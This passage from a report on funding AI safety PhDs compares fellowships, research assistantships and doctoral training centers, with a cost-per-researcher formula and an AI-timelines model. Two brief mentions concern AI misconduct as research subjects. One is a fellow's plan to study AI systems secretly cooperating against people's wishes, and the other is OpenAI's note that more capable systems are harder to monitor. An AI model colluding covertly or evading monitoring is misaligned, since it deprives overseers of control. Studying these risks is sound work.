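Open Philanthropy also wanted to build a community. In its 2020 announcement, it planned to bring fellows together once or twice a year to learn about each other's work. These meetings might prevent the isolation that one GRFP fellow described. They cost little compared with five years of tuition, and a funder could also invite students it doesn't fund.

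### Why there was no class after 2022

Open Philanthropy's list of grants includes no class after 2022, and there seems to have been no call for applications after October 2021. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have explained why.

Lack of money is a possible but not very convincing reason. Berger reported in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that the organization's available assets had lost almost half their value in 2022. The organization still recommended more than $650 million in grants that year, up from roughly $400 million in 2021, and expected to recommend over $700 million in 2023. The last class of fellows cost less than 0.3% of the 2022 total.

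It seems more likely that Open Philanthropy had found other ways to support the same kind of work. In April 2022, the month it announced the last class, it also gave $14.5 million to alignment research projects, mostly led by professors. It was running other programs for individuals too, and Berger mentions that some of its open calls led to scholarships. So doctoral students may still get money from Coefficient Giving, but not through a named fellowship with its own selection process and annual class.

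### The Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship and its pause

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, named its fellowship after a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. FLI's *Technical PhD Fellowships* lists 15 fellows: eight from 2022, three from 2023, and two each from 2024 and 2025. Open Philanthropy's program also supported five of the 2022 fellows, so the two programs supported 51 different people.

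FLI's terms are similar to Open Philanthropy's. At universities in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, FLI pays tuition, fees and the program's usual stipend, up to $40,000 a year, for five years, according to Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026*. Fellows also get $10,000 for expenses such as travel and computing, and FLI may extend the funding. FLI also reimburses shortlisted applicants for the cost of applying to up to five doctoral programs.

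FLI restricts topics much more than Open Philanthropy did. Fellows must work on "AI existential safety", which means studying how AI could cause human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe, or doing technical work that could greatly reduce that risk. Making AI systems more capable does not count, and neither does preventing crashes by self-driving cars, unless the crash prevention is part of a coherent plan to reduce existential risk. Within those limits, fellows can choose their own question.

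Students who have already started a doctorate are eligible only if they would not otherwise have funding for this research. This rule should reduce displacement, but FLI can't easily check whether applicants meet it, since a student whose professor would have allowed a safety project anyway has an incentive to deny it.

The latest terms also require fellows to agree that if they join certain AI companies within two years of finishing the fellowship, even to work on a safety team, they will donate half of their gross pay each month, including stock and bonuses. The rule applies to companies that FLI considers to be racing to build highly capable AI without pushing for strong, binding regulation, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

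The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wants a research community without financial conflicts of interest and believes that moves to leading AI companies do more harm than good. Its condition against such moves may keep some graduates in universities and nonprofits, but it may also discourage applicants who hope to work on safety at one of those companies. A funder who counts such jobs as a success would see the loss of those applicants as a drawback. The condition would also make a later evaluation harder to interpret, because FLI's fellows might avoid companies for reasons unrelated to their training.

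The Future of Life Institute (FLI) accepted no applications for its technical doctoral fellowship in fall 2026. It is pausing to "reflect on the program and reassess its direction", and has given no date for a decision. FLI's *Fellowships* shows that the pause also covers its postdoctoral fellowship and its doctoral fellowship on US–China AI governance. The governance fellowship offers the same money as the technical one, according to FLI's *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships*.

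FLI has paused new applications but has not announced an end to existing awards. Students who hoped to start in 2027 on this money will need other funding. The technical classes had shrunk from eight fellows to two before the pause, though it isn't clear whether this was because FLI had less money, stricter standards or fewer suitable applicants.

### Smaller and shorter fellowships

The Cooperative AI Foundation supports research on how AI systems interact with each other and with people. For its 2026 class it chose 14 fellows from 240 applicants, 35% more than in 2025, according to its announcement, *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. All of them get annual budgets for conferences and computing, travel to the foundation's events, and a chance to work with its researchers.

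Most of the Cooperative AI Foundation's PhD fellows don't get money to live on. The foundation pays up to $40,000 a year, for up to three years, only to fellows it calls Scholars, who ranked in the top 1% of applicants, which would be two or three people. According to *PhD Fellowship, Cooperative AI (2026)*, it doesn't cover anyone's tuition, and it doesn't restrict fellows by nationality or location.

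This arrangement mostly supplements a student's existing funding. Nine of the 14 fellows already described themselves as doctoral students, and one, Annie Ulichney at Berkeley, held a GRFP fellowship. NSF pays for Ulichney's studies, and the foundation adds computing, travel and contact with people in the field. A student with no other funding would gain much less, because even $40,000 a year doesn't pay for a place at a university that charges tuition.

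The foundation judged applicants partly on the likely impact of their proposed research, so it knew more about what it was paying for than Open Philanthropy did. But the most convincing proposals may come from students who would have done the work anyway. Aashiq Muhamed, for example, was already studying the inner workings of AI models, and plans to use the fellowship to study how AI systems might secretly cooperate against people's wishes. For such a student, the extra money might pay for larger experiments but not change the subject of the doctorate.

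OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* describes a much larger but much shorter award for graduate students, worth $150,000 over one year, with half for the student's living costs and half for computing and research. The award was part of a $10 million program that OpenAI ran with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive. The program also gave grants of $100,000 to $2 million to academic laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers. OpenAI promised a decision within four weeks of the deadline.

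| | Open Phil AI Fellowship | Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship | Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship | OpenAI Superalignment Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living costs, per year | $40,000 | Up to $40,000 | Up to $40,000, for Scholars only | $75,000 |
| Tuition | Yes | Yes | No | No separate payment |
| Research expenses | $10,000 a year | $10,000 a year | Conference and computing budgets | $75,000 |
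| Length | To the end of year 5 | 5 years | Living costs for up to 3 years | 1 year |
| Topic | Any within AI | AI existential safety | Cooperation involving AI systems | Alignment of very capable AI |

The OpenAI award paid about twice as much for living costs as the GRFP does, but its $75,000 for research was more unusual. Experiments on large AI models need a lot of computing, so a student who is free to choose a topic may still be unable to afford them. OpenAI required no earlier work on alignment and said it especially wanted people new to the subject. One year of funding would not cover a doctorate, but it could let a student already in a doctoral program try a safety project.

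Students with this funding depended on a company whose products they might need to criticize. FLI's fellowship avoids that conflict, though FLI has strong views about AI companies and regulation. Any private fellowship gives its funder some influence over which questions students consider worth asking, even when nobody assigns them a project.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, leads the Alignment Project, a group of public, corporate and philanthropic funders. The group launched in July 2025 with £15 million. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project*, the group had awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects by the end of its first round, an average of about £450,000 each.

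The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) allows universities to use grants to pay for doctoral students who work on the funded project, but the money is "not intended to cover a full four-year PhD". Most projects should last 6 to 24 months, so a student who started a four-year doctorate on a two-year project would need new funding halfway through.

Students can't lead a project unless they have an employment contract with the university, which UK doctoral students usually don't have. Those without a contract can join as collaborators. In practice, the arrangement resembles a research assistantship.

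This funding also has some of the risks of an assistantship. If the lead researcher moves to another university, the funding agreement ends. The institute normally reimburses a university's costs monthly, provided the project reports its progress, so the university has to cover a student's pay first. A large university can do this easily, but a small research organization might struggle.

The Alignment Project's timetable made it hard to recruit new students. The UK AI Security Institute planned to make funding decisions in November 2025 and wanted projects to start within about two weeks of signing an agreement, according to *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. Doctoral programs usually admit students once a year, months in advance. The institute agreed to allow time for recruitment, but many professors would probably have found it simpler to employ students they already had. In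 those cases, the grants would increase safety research without adding doctoral students.

The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* also bars universities from charging for training and development, because teams are expected to have the skills they need already. This is the opposite of NIH's approach to training grants. Students on the Alignment Project may still learn from its research sponsors, institute experts assigned to follow each project, who typically hold monthly calls with the team.

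The institute said it was unlikely to run a similar program in 2026 but expected to offer other academic grants. A gap between grant rounds matters more to a doctoral student with two years of study left than to a professor with several sources of funding.

Schmidt Sciences, one of the Alignment Project's funders, allows professors to use grants under *The Science of Trustworthy AI Research Agenda* (2026) for doctoral students. It doesn't require universities to contribute their own money, and it limits their overhead costs to 10% of an award, so a $1 million grant leaves at least $900,000 for research.

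### Coefficient Giving's grants to academics

Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists 24 recipients of the $14.5 million the funder awarded that April. Most were university researchers, including Samuel Bowman at New York University and Chelsea Finn at Stanford. This round cost more than all five classes of the AI Fellowship combined. Some of the grants led to further support. David Bau at Northeastern University, for example, later received another $562,128 over two years to study how language models work.

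Three years later, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered roughly $40 million. Researchers could request salaries for themselves and their collaborators on projects typically lasting six months to two years. The call did not mention doctoral students, but a research assistant's pay would fit within the salaries it covered. It directed people at any stage who wanted to build a career in the field to a separate career development program.

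It also offered start-up money to new professors. This could affect doctorates for longer than a single project grant, because new professors often use start-up money to hire their first students and may supervise others for decades. The benefit to AI safety would depend on whether the professor stayed in the field after the money ran out.

Coefficient Giving now spends far more on technical safety research than it did when it ran the fellowship. Its technical AI safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a job description from MATS, a training program for safety researchers. That total includes grants to organizations outside universities, so it doesn't show how much reached doctoral students.

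Some of the money passes through other organizations. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, uses $12 million from Open Philanthropy to support academics and independent researchers, according to its *Grantmaking*. It has considered only people nominated by trusted experts, because it doesn't have enough staff to assess open applications. This process is likely to miss good students whose supervisors don't know anyone in AI safety.

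Funders generally announce the professors who win grants but not the students those professors pay. A researcher could look up most of the 51 fellows today, but nobody outside the universities could easily list the research assistants on these grants. The field therefore has much less evidence on assistantships than on fellowships, though it may now pay for more assistantships.

### A doctoral center for safe AI

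SAINTS, a doctoral center at the University of York, is the closest thing to a training grant in AI safety. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, supports the center through a national program of AI doctoral centers. The University of York's *UKRI AI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems (SAINTS)* calls it the first multidisciplinary doctoral program in the UK to focus solely on AI safety.

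The center recruits students from computer science, philosophy, law, sociology, economics and other subjects, and accepts applications between November and January. Its students study how to show that increasingly independent AI systems remain safe throughout their use, as the systems and their surroundings change. This topic is broader than that of FLI's fellowship, which covers extreme risks, and could include systems used in hospitals or vehicles.

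A center can combine subjects that a single professor's grant would rarely cover. A law student and an engineer could take the same courses and learn what each other's field requires of a safe system. Students also join others working on related problems, which could be valuable at a university where few professors study AI safety.

UKRI's (2023) rules for AI doctoral centers allowed partners outside the university to help design a center, pay for some of the students, supervise them jointly, or provide data and equipment. A hospital or manufacturer could give students access to a real system they could not study otherwise, but it could also steer them toward its own problems, as a professor's grant might.

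It is too early to judge the center by its graduates. UKRI was still explaining how to submit full proposals in May 2023, so a student on a four-year doctorate could not finish before the second half of 2027. York could then at least compare the center's completion rate with that of other doctoral students in the same departments. As with NIH's training grants, the comparison would need to account for how the center chose its students.

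### Where the fellows went

Official lists and later announcements make it possible to follow some fellows. The table shows four of them.

| Fellow | Class | At the time of the award | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Maddison | Open Phil, 2018 | Doctoral student at Oxford and research scientist at DeepMind; founding member of the AlphaGo project | Supervising a doctoral student at Toronto by 2020 |
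| Ruth Fong | Open Phil, 2018 | Doctoral student at Oxford; former Rhodes Scholar | At Princeton by 2022, with an Open Philanthropy alignment grant |
| Collin Burns | Open Phil, 2021 | About to start a doctorate at Berkeley | Contributor to OpenAI's Superalignment grants program |
| Zhijing Jin | Open Phil and FLI, 2022 | Doctoral student at the Max Planck Institute and ETH Zürich | Assistant professor at Toronto |

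Maddison's student Dami Choi won an Open Phil fellowship in 2020. Among other fellows, Dan Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI. Fellows can also succeed outside safety, as Aidan Gomez did when he co-founded Cohere, a company that sells language models.

These examples don't show what effect the money had. They come from fellows who did well, who are much easier to find than those who left research or never finished. The fellows were also exceptional before they won. Maddison and Brown had each already received a best paper award at a leading machine learning conference, and two members of the 2019 class had shared one at another. People with such records would probably have had strong careers on any kind of funding.

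Their advisers could also explain part of their success. Moritz Hardt at Berkeley advised four of the 41 Open Phil fellows, and Jacob Steinhardt, whose group Open Philanthropy named as working on alignment, advised three. Students in the same groups who had no fellowship may have done similar work and found similar jobs.

FLI lists publications by its fellows, but the list is not enough to evaluate the fellowship. Of the 15 papers, 11 come from Jin's research group, and ten of the 15 fellows have no paper on the list. One of Jin's papers appeared in 2022, the year of the award, so the fellowship may have had little to do with it. Three fellows from the 2022 class, Stephen Casper, Cynthia Chen and Usman Anwar, worked together on a paper about the limits of training AI with human feedback. The fellowship may have brought them together, but AI safety is a small field and they could have met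 anyway.

Open Philanthropy and FLI have the information for a better test. Open Philanthropy received more than 1,100 applications for its first four classes and made 30 awards, so it must have turned down many strong students. FLI has a record of the people it shortlisted. Either funder could check which of the applicants it narrowly rejected finished a doctorate, what they studied, and whether they worked on safety afterwards.

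Such a comparison would be too small to detect an effect on completion like the GRFP's 2 or 3 percentage points. With 41 fellows, 41 near-winners and a completion rate of about 85%, the margin of error would be roughly 15 points either way. But the comparison could detect a large effect on what people work on. If 80% of fellows and 40% of near-winners went into AI safety, the difference would be far larger than chance could easily explain. FLI could look for a difference like this while it decides what to do with its fellowship.

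## Choosing a mechanism for AI safety doctorates: arguments and a worked budget

AI safety funders could soon pay for many more doctorates. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that Coefficient Giving made about $400 million in AI safety grants in 2025 and may make $1 billion in 2026. A hundred doctorates at $400,000 each would cost 4% of the 2026 figure. With this much money available, the best way to fund doctorates depends on what else is scarce, which could be students who want to work on safety, professors who can supervise them, places in doctoral programs, or computing.

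### What is in short supply

Students don't seem to be scarce. "Academia is not hurting for students," Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Applications to MATS, a training program for safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to figures in the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*. But someone who applies for three months of training may not want a five-year doctorate.

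Good supervisors are probably harder to find. MATS has more willing mentors than it wants to use, since it accepted every mentor who applied in 2022 but only 27% of those who applied for its winter 2026 program. Universities have fewer people to choose from, because usually only a professor can supervise a doctorate, and many professors who know AI well have never worked on safety.

US universities have cut doctoral admissions, but a student interested in safety can still add to the field by taking a place that would have gone to someone with other interests. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by a writer who left a German doctoral program, counts this in favor of doctorates. By contrast, a safety organization that turned the same person down would hire another safety researcher.

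The same writer often dropped ideas for experiments because they needed too much computing power, but called this a medium-sized problem. Academics can test many ideas on small models, and some work, such as building tests for AI systems, doesn't require training a large model.

### Fellowships for students

A fellowship lets a student work on safety with a professor who has no safety grant, which greatly widens the choice of supervisors. Adam Gleave, a former Open Phil fellow and co-founder of FAR.AI, argues in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (2024) that professors in top departments are comparable to senior team leads at the best industry laboratories. With a hands-off adviser, a student can work on almost any topic.

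Students who bring their own money might also draw professors into the field. Transformer cites a 2024 paper in which Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe write that some professors in language research took up interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, partly because students wanted advisers for it.

Fellowships are wasteful, however, if the winners would have done the same research with other funding. Strong students in AI have many other sources of funding. Google alone is giving $13 million to 148 doctoral fellows in 2026, about $88,000 each (Yeh 2026, *Meet the 2026 Google PhD Fellows*).

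Coefficient Giving tries to avoid this problem in its *Career development and transition funding*, which pays for graduate study, internships and career changes. The funder looks for people who can't find enough money elsewhere, or whose other funding restricts their research or requires them to teach. It may turn down promising applicants who have equivalent support. Recipients must report any other income, and the funder can change the grant in response.

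Even this rule doesn't ensure that each grant produces an additional doctorate. Cecil Abungu, who received a grant for a doctorate in law and AI at Cambridge, says that without the grant, other paid work would probably have had to cover the cost. If so, the grant freed up time for research, which is useful, but Abungu might have earned the doctorate anyway.

Fellows whose supervisors know little about safety also need help judging which results matter for it. Gleave thinks a doctorate is excellent training in getting research to work but does very little to teach this judgement. He suggests that students attend safety conferences, do internships, or spend time at places where many safety researchers work. A funder could pay for these or find each fellow a second mentor.

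The Cooperative AI Foundation has been withdrawing tuition and living support from its PhD fellowship. The 2025 fellowship covered tuition and up to $40,000 a year in living costs, but in 2026 only its few Scholars got money to live on. The 2027 fellowship will cover neither tuition nor living costs, according to *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*. Fellows will get $7,000 a year for conferences and computing, $600 for wellbeing and productivity, and contact with other researchers. As in 2026, students without other funding gain little, and $7,000 doesn't pay for large experiments.

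The foundation also asks how likely it is that somebody else would soon do very similar research. This is a sensible question for any funder, because a doctorate that wouldn't happen without the grant can still produce research that others would soon have done.

### Research assistantships through professors

A grant to a professor brings in a supervisor who has already agreed to work on the topic, and it can support several students. *Industrializing a small field* (2026) argues that funders should approach senior academics with money instead of waiting for applications, to get whole computer science groups to change focus. It gives the example of a cryptography framework, invented by Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, that AI verification researchers have adopted. Aumann and Lindell are obvious people to fund, but the writer found no public sign that any safety funder had asked them to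 do more.

Funding professors also saves a funder's staff time. If a funder chooses 30 professors and each hires three students, it supports 90 students without reading thousands of student applications. This could be important, since FAR.AI has limited its grants to nominated researchers for lack of staff.

Whether the grants create new doctoral places is harder to tell. Coefficient Giving has funded two Waterloo professors, Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi, to work with their doctoral students and a postdoctoral researcher on making groups of AI agents more reliable (University of Waterloo, *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant*). As with the Alignment Project's grants, the money may pay students the professors already have instead of adding new ones. A funder that wants more students could make part of each grant conditional on taking on a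 new student, and time its decisions to fit university admissions.

The main objection to assistantships is the loss of freedom. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* advises students to avoid places tied to a professor's grant, because they take away the most attractive feature of a doctorate, its freedom. This matters most for people who want to become what Gleave calls research leads, who develop new lines of research and supervise others, because they need practice at choosing questions. But Gleave says that in many well-run groups, new students work closely with experienced ones before becoming more independent. An assistantship could therefore suit the first two years of a doctorate much better than the last two.

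Professors may also relabel their existing work as AI safety. *The role of academia in AI safety* predicts that a university given money for a professorship in AI safety would spend it on its professors' existing research and mention AI safety in its press releases. It considers a grant for a particular project led by a known professor very different, since the funder can judge the person and the work.

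### Training grants to departments

A training grant can give safety students colleagues and courses that a single professor can't provide. Gleave points out that doctoral students learn from other students, postdoctoral researchers and classes as well as from their advisers. A shared course on which safety problems matter, and why, would fill the gap Gleave sees in ordinary doctorates. Students on fellowships and assistantships could take it too.

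It is hard to find enough supervisors for a center at one university. Suppose a university has three professors who work on safety, and each can take one new student a year. A center that admits ten students a year would have to place seven with other professors. Those seven might get good supervision in machine learning or law, but they would depend on the center's courses to learn about safety. Only a few universities have enough safety faculty for a large center, although several universities could run one together. The prediction about relabeling also applies more strongly to a center than to a professor's grant, because the funder leaves more decisions to the university.

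A funder could pay for the training without paying the students. Coefficient Giving has an open call for capacity-building, which includes courses and mentorship programs. Its grants average about $300,000 and often last several years, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026). An average grant may be less than the cost of one doctorate, but it could pay for a course, visiting mentors and regular meetings for students who already have salaries.

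### The cost of an additional safety researcher

The following formula puts these arguments into numbers:

Cost per additional safety researcher = T × (1 + h) ÷ (a × c × r)

T is the cost of one award, and h is the university's overhead as a share of T. Additionality, a, is the share of awards leading to a safety doctorate that would not otherwise have happened. The share of students who finish is c, and the share of graduates who then work on safety is r.

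All the inputs in the table are assumptions. In the first two columns, most fellows would have found other money, and half the assistantships create a new safety doctorate. In the last two, the funder instead finds students who can't get other support, and professors mostly move existing students onto the grant.

| | Fellowship, low additionality | Assistantship, high additionality | Fellowship, high additionality | Assistantship, low additionality |
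|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| h | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| a | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| c | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| r | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cost per additional safety researcher | $3.9 million | $1.8 million | $1.3 million | $3.0 million |

The first figure is based on 100 fellowships, which cost $40 million. If 85 fellows finish and 60% of those go into safety, that makes 51 safety researchers. But only a fifth of them, about ten, are additional, so each additional researcher costs $3.9 million.

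The $400,000 award is realistic for a full fellowship. Under the terms in the Future of Life Institute's *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowship*, five years of stipend and a single $10,000 research fund come to $210,000. That leaves $190,000, or $38,000 a year, for tuition and fees. The completion rate is close to that of GRFP fellows, though computer science students finish less often. No good evidence supports the values of a, and r is also a guess.

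In the first comparison, the fellowship is cheaper than the assistantship if its additionality is above about 0.43. More generally, with these overheads and everything else equal, a fellowship is cheaper whenever its additionality is at least 87% of the assistantship's. The other inputs matter much less. If assistantships led 65% of graduates into safety instead of 60%, perhaps for the reasons that biomedical research assistants more often went into research, the fellowship's break-even point would rise only from 0.43 to 0.47. If completion rose by 2 or 3 percentage points, as with the GRFP, the cost would change by about 3%.

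A small supplement is unlikely to change many careers, but it also needs far less additionality. Five years of the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2027 budgets would cost $38,000, excluding equipment and travel to events. With the same completion rate and share going into safety, this would match the $1.8 million assistantship if 4% of the doctorates it supplemented produced an additional safety researcher.

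A training grant is harder to fit into the formula because its courses can benefit students it doesn't pay. If the courses added $50,000 per student and overhead were 8%, as on NIH training grants, the program would need an additionality of 0.53 to match the $1.8 million assistantship. It could need less if many other students took the courses.

The formula assumes that the additional students are as likely as the rest to finish and work on safety, which may not hold. If the money attracts people who were undecided about safety and only 30% of them stay in the field, the fellowship's cost per additional safety researcher rises from $3.9 million to $7.8 million. Some of the additional students would also have gone straight into a safety job without a doctorate. For them, the funder pays for five years of training, and the benefit is whatever that training adds to their later work.

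The formula also omits research done during the doctorate, which could be a large part of the benefit. A student who publishes useful work and then leaves without a degree counts as zero, even if that student takes a safety job. Five years of support costs $400,000, or $80,000 a year. Each additional year of a student's safety research would therefore cost $400,000 through a fellowship with an additionality of 0.2, and $184,000 through an assistantship with an additionality of 0.5 and 15% overhead.

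Funders could replace the guesses about additionality with evidence by asking applicants and professors, before making awards, what they would do without the money. Applicants have a reason to exaggerate their need, so funders would still need to check what the ones they reject go on to do.

### Whether a doctorate takes too long

A student who starts a five-year doctorate in fall 2027 would finish in 2032. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, when that student would still be in the first year. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that the company has already met its earlier goal of an automated "research intern". This system can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) reports that the automated researcher would also set its own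 research questions.

OpenAI says an automated AI researcher could also do safety research. If the company meets its target, AI might do most of the work that someone graduating in 2032 trained for. For now, people set OpenAI's research priorities and decide which results to pursue. In more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human had to intervene at least once. Skill in coding and running experiments is therefore likely to lose value sooner than judgment about what to study, which doctorates are supposed to develop. But a system that chose its own questions well would compete with researchers on that judgment too.

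Gleave estimates that it takes about five years to become a research lead. A doctorate therefore looks unattractive to someone who expects AI to transform the world within five years, but if that takes ten years, the graduate would have about five left for research. In the discussion of the post, one reader objected that "within ten years" is different from "in ten years", because the change could come next year. Another replied that research doesn't have to be useful in every future. If a doctorate made someone's research three times as good, it could be worthwhile even if it halved the time left for research.

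We can test this disagreement with a simple model. Suppose that each year there is a fixed chance that human safety research stops mattering, either because AI does it better or because it is too late. One person starts a research job now, and another does a five-year doctorate first. The table shows how much more valuable per year the second person's research after the doctorate must be for the two to contribute equally on average. The last column assumes that research during the doctorate is worth half as much as research in the job. The model ignores retirement.

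| Chance each year that human safety research stops mattering | Chance it still matters after 5 years | Improvement needed, if doctoral research counts for nothing | Improvement needed, if doctoral research counts half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| 10% | 59% | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 20% | 33% | 3.1 times | 2.0 times |
| 30% | 17% | 5.9 times | 3.5 times |

Tripling the quality of someone's research would justify the wait at 10% a year, and even at 20% if the doctoral research is useful, but not at 30%. Nobody has measured how much a doctorate improves safety research, and a threefold gain seems optimistic for someone who could have learned from a strong team in a job. Still, a funder who considers 2028 a plausible but far from certain date for automated research can reasonably pay for some doctorates, especially those in which students work on safety from the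 start.

Under the same model, at 20% a year, only a third of the additional graduates would finish while their work still mattered, so the $1.8 million assistantship would cost about $5.5 million per useful graduate. This favors paying students who are already two or three years into a doctorate and want to switch to safety, since they will finish sooner.

*Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* puts more weight on whether research suits the person. But it accepts that a doctorate taken mainly to build skills looks worse if AI is advancing very fast, partly because the most advanced models are harder to study at a university.

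### Short fellowships as an alternative

OpenAI's Safety Fellowship runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027, so its first fellows will finish before a doctorate funded now could begin (OpenAI, 2026). Fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing and mentors, and OpenAI expects each to produce something substantial, such as a paper or dataset. It prioritizes research ability over credentials. Fellows don't get access to OpenAI's internal systems, so the program lacks one advantage that company research might have had over university research.

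Relying on a company also carries risks. OpenAI announced the fellowship hours after The New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved two safety teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*. Outside fellows usually have no authority over which products a company releases, and OpenAI did not explain how it would use the fellows' findings, as Campus Technology notes in *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research*.

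MATS offers a better-established alternative. Its summer 2026 program lasted 12 weeks and gave each fellow $15,000 to live on, $12,000 for computing, and housing and meals, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*. It has trained 446 fellows in four years, and about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. MATS has added an autumn program, whose terms are in *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, and now plans to run three programs a year.

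If each MATS place costs $75,000 including staff and housing, which is a guess, and 80% of fellows go into safety, MATS would match the $1.8 million assistantship with an additionality of about 5%. That means only one fellow in 19 would need to be someone who would not otherwise have earned a place in the field.

Short programs look cheap by this measure, but the people counted may not be equivalent to doctoral graduates. Gleave argues for doctorates on the grounds that research leads need years of practice at developing and testing ideas. In the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*, one critic claimed that half the people finishing a recent MATS program couldn't really explain why AI might threaten human existence. A defender of the program replied that mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on a coding test had all improved. Both claims could be true if MATS is selecting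 better engineers who have thought less about safety.

The 80% figure is also weak evidence of MATS's effect, since many applicants were probably already looking for safety jobs. MATS warns that its 2025 alumni survey, which 123 people answered, is skewed toward successful and engaged alumni.

Short programs can also lead into doctorates. A few months of research helps people find out whether they would enjoy a doctorate, and gives them a mentor who can recommend them. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, from late 2024, is aimed partly at people who have just finished a program like MATS and have no job lined up. It argues that a doctorate gives them about as much freedom as a series of short research grants, with much more security.

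### The case for still funding doctorates

AI companies have reasons to discourage some kinds of safety research. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. Doctoral students have less computing and less access to the newest models, but they can publish criticism without asking a company. Transformer also argues that safety research needs more scrutiny from outside its own small community, and that peer review and years of training help scientists earn public trust. (Coefficient Giving is the publication's main funder.)

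More automated research could increase the need for people who can check it. OpenAI says that more capable systems can become harder to monitor and that it doesn't yet know how to automate AI development fully and safely. If AI systems produce much of the evidence that other AI systems are safe, governments will need people outside the companies to check that evidence. Gleave says that a doctorate teaches habits that safety researchers without this training often neglect, such as comparing results with a simple baseline, repeating experiments and reporting uncertainty. The same habits are useful for checking an AI system's research.

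Asterisk's *Saving Academics from Themselves* argues more broadly that society will depend more on slow institutions as AI speeds up everything else. For safety, this is convincing only if universities produce results in time to affect decisions. That is another reason to favor doctorates in which students publish safety research early over ones in which they spend several years on general preparation.

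OpenAI's target could also slip. If doctoral funding stops in 2027 and AI still can't direct its own research in 2032, funders will have no quick way to produce the missing graduates. There would also be fewer people to supervise the next group of students. Funding some doctorates protects against this, while short fellowships provide researchers for the next few years.

*You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* points out that students can leave a doctorate if a better opportunity appears or if AI advances faster than they expected, although leaving may upset an adviser and make professors warier of the next safety student. If a fellow leaves after two years, a five-year award of $400,000 has cost about $160,000, and the funder can spend the rest on someone else. The funder can guarantee all five years to give the student security, and still say from the start that leaving early for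 more urgent safety work is acceptable.
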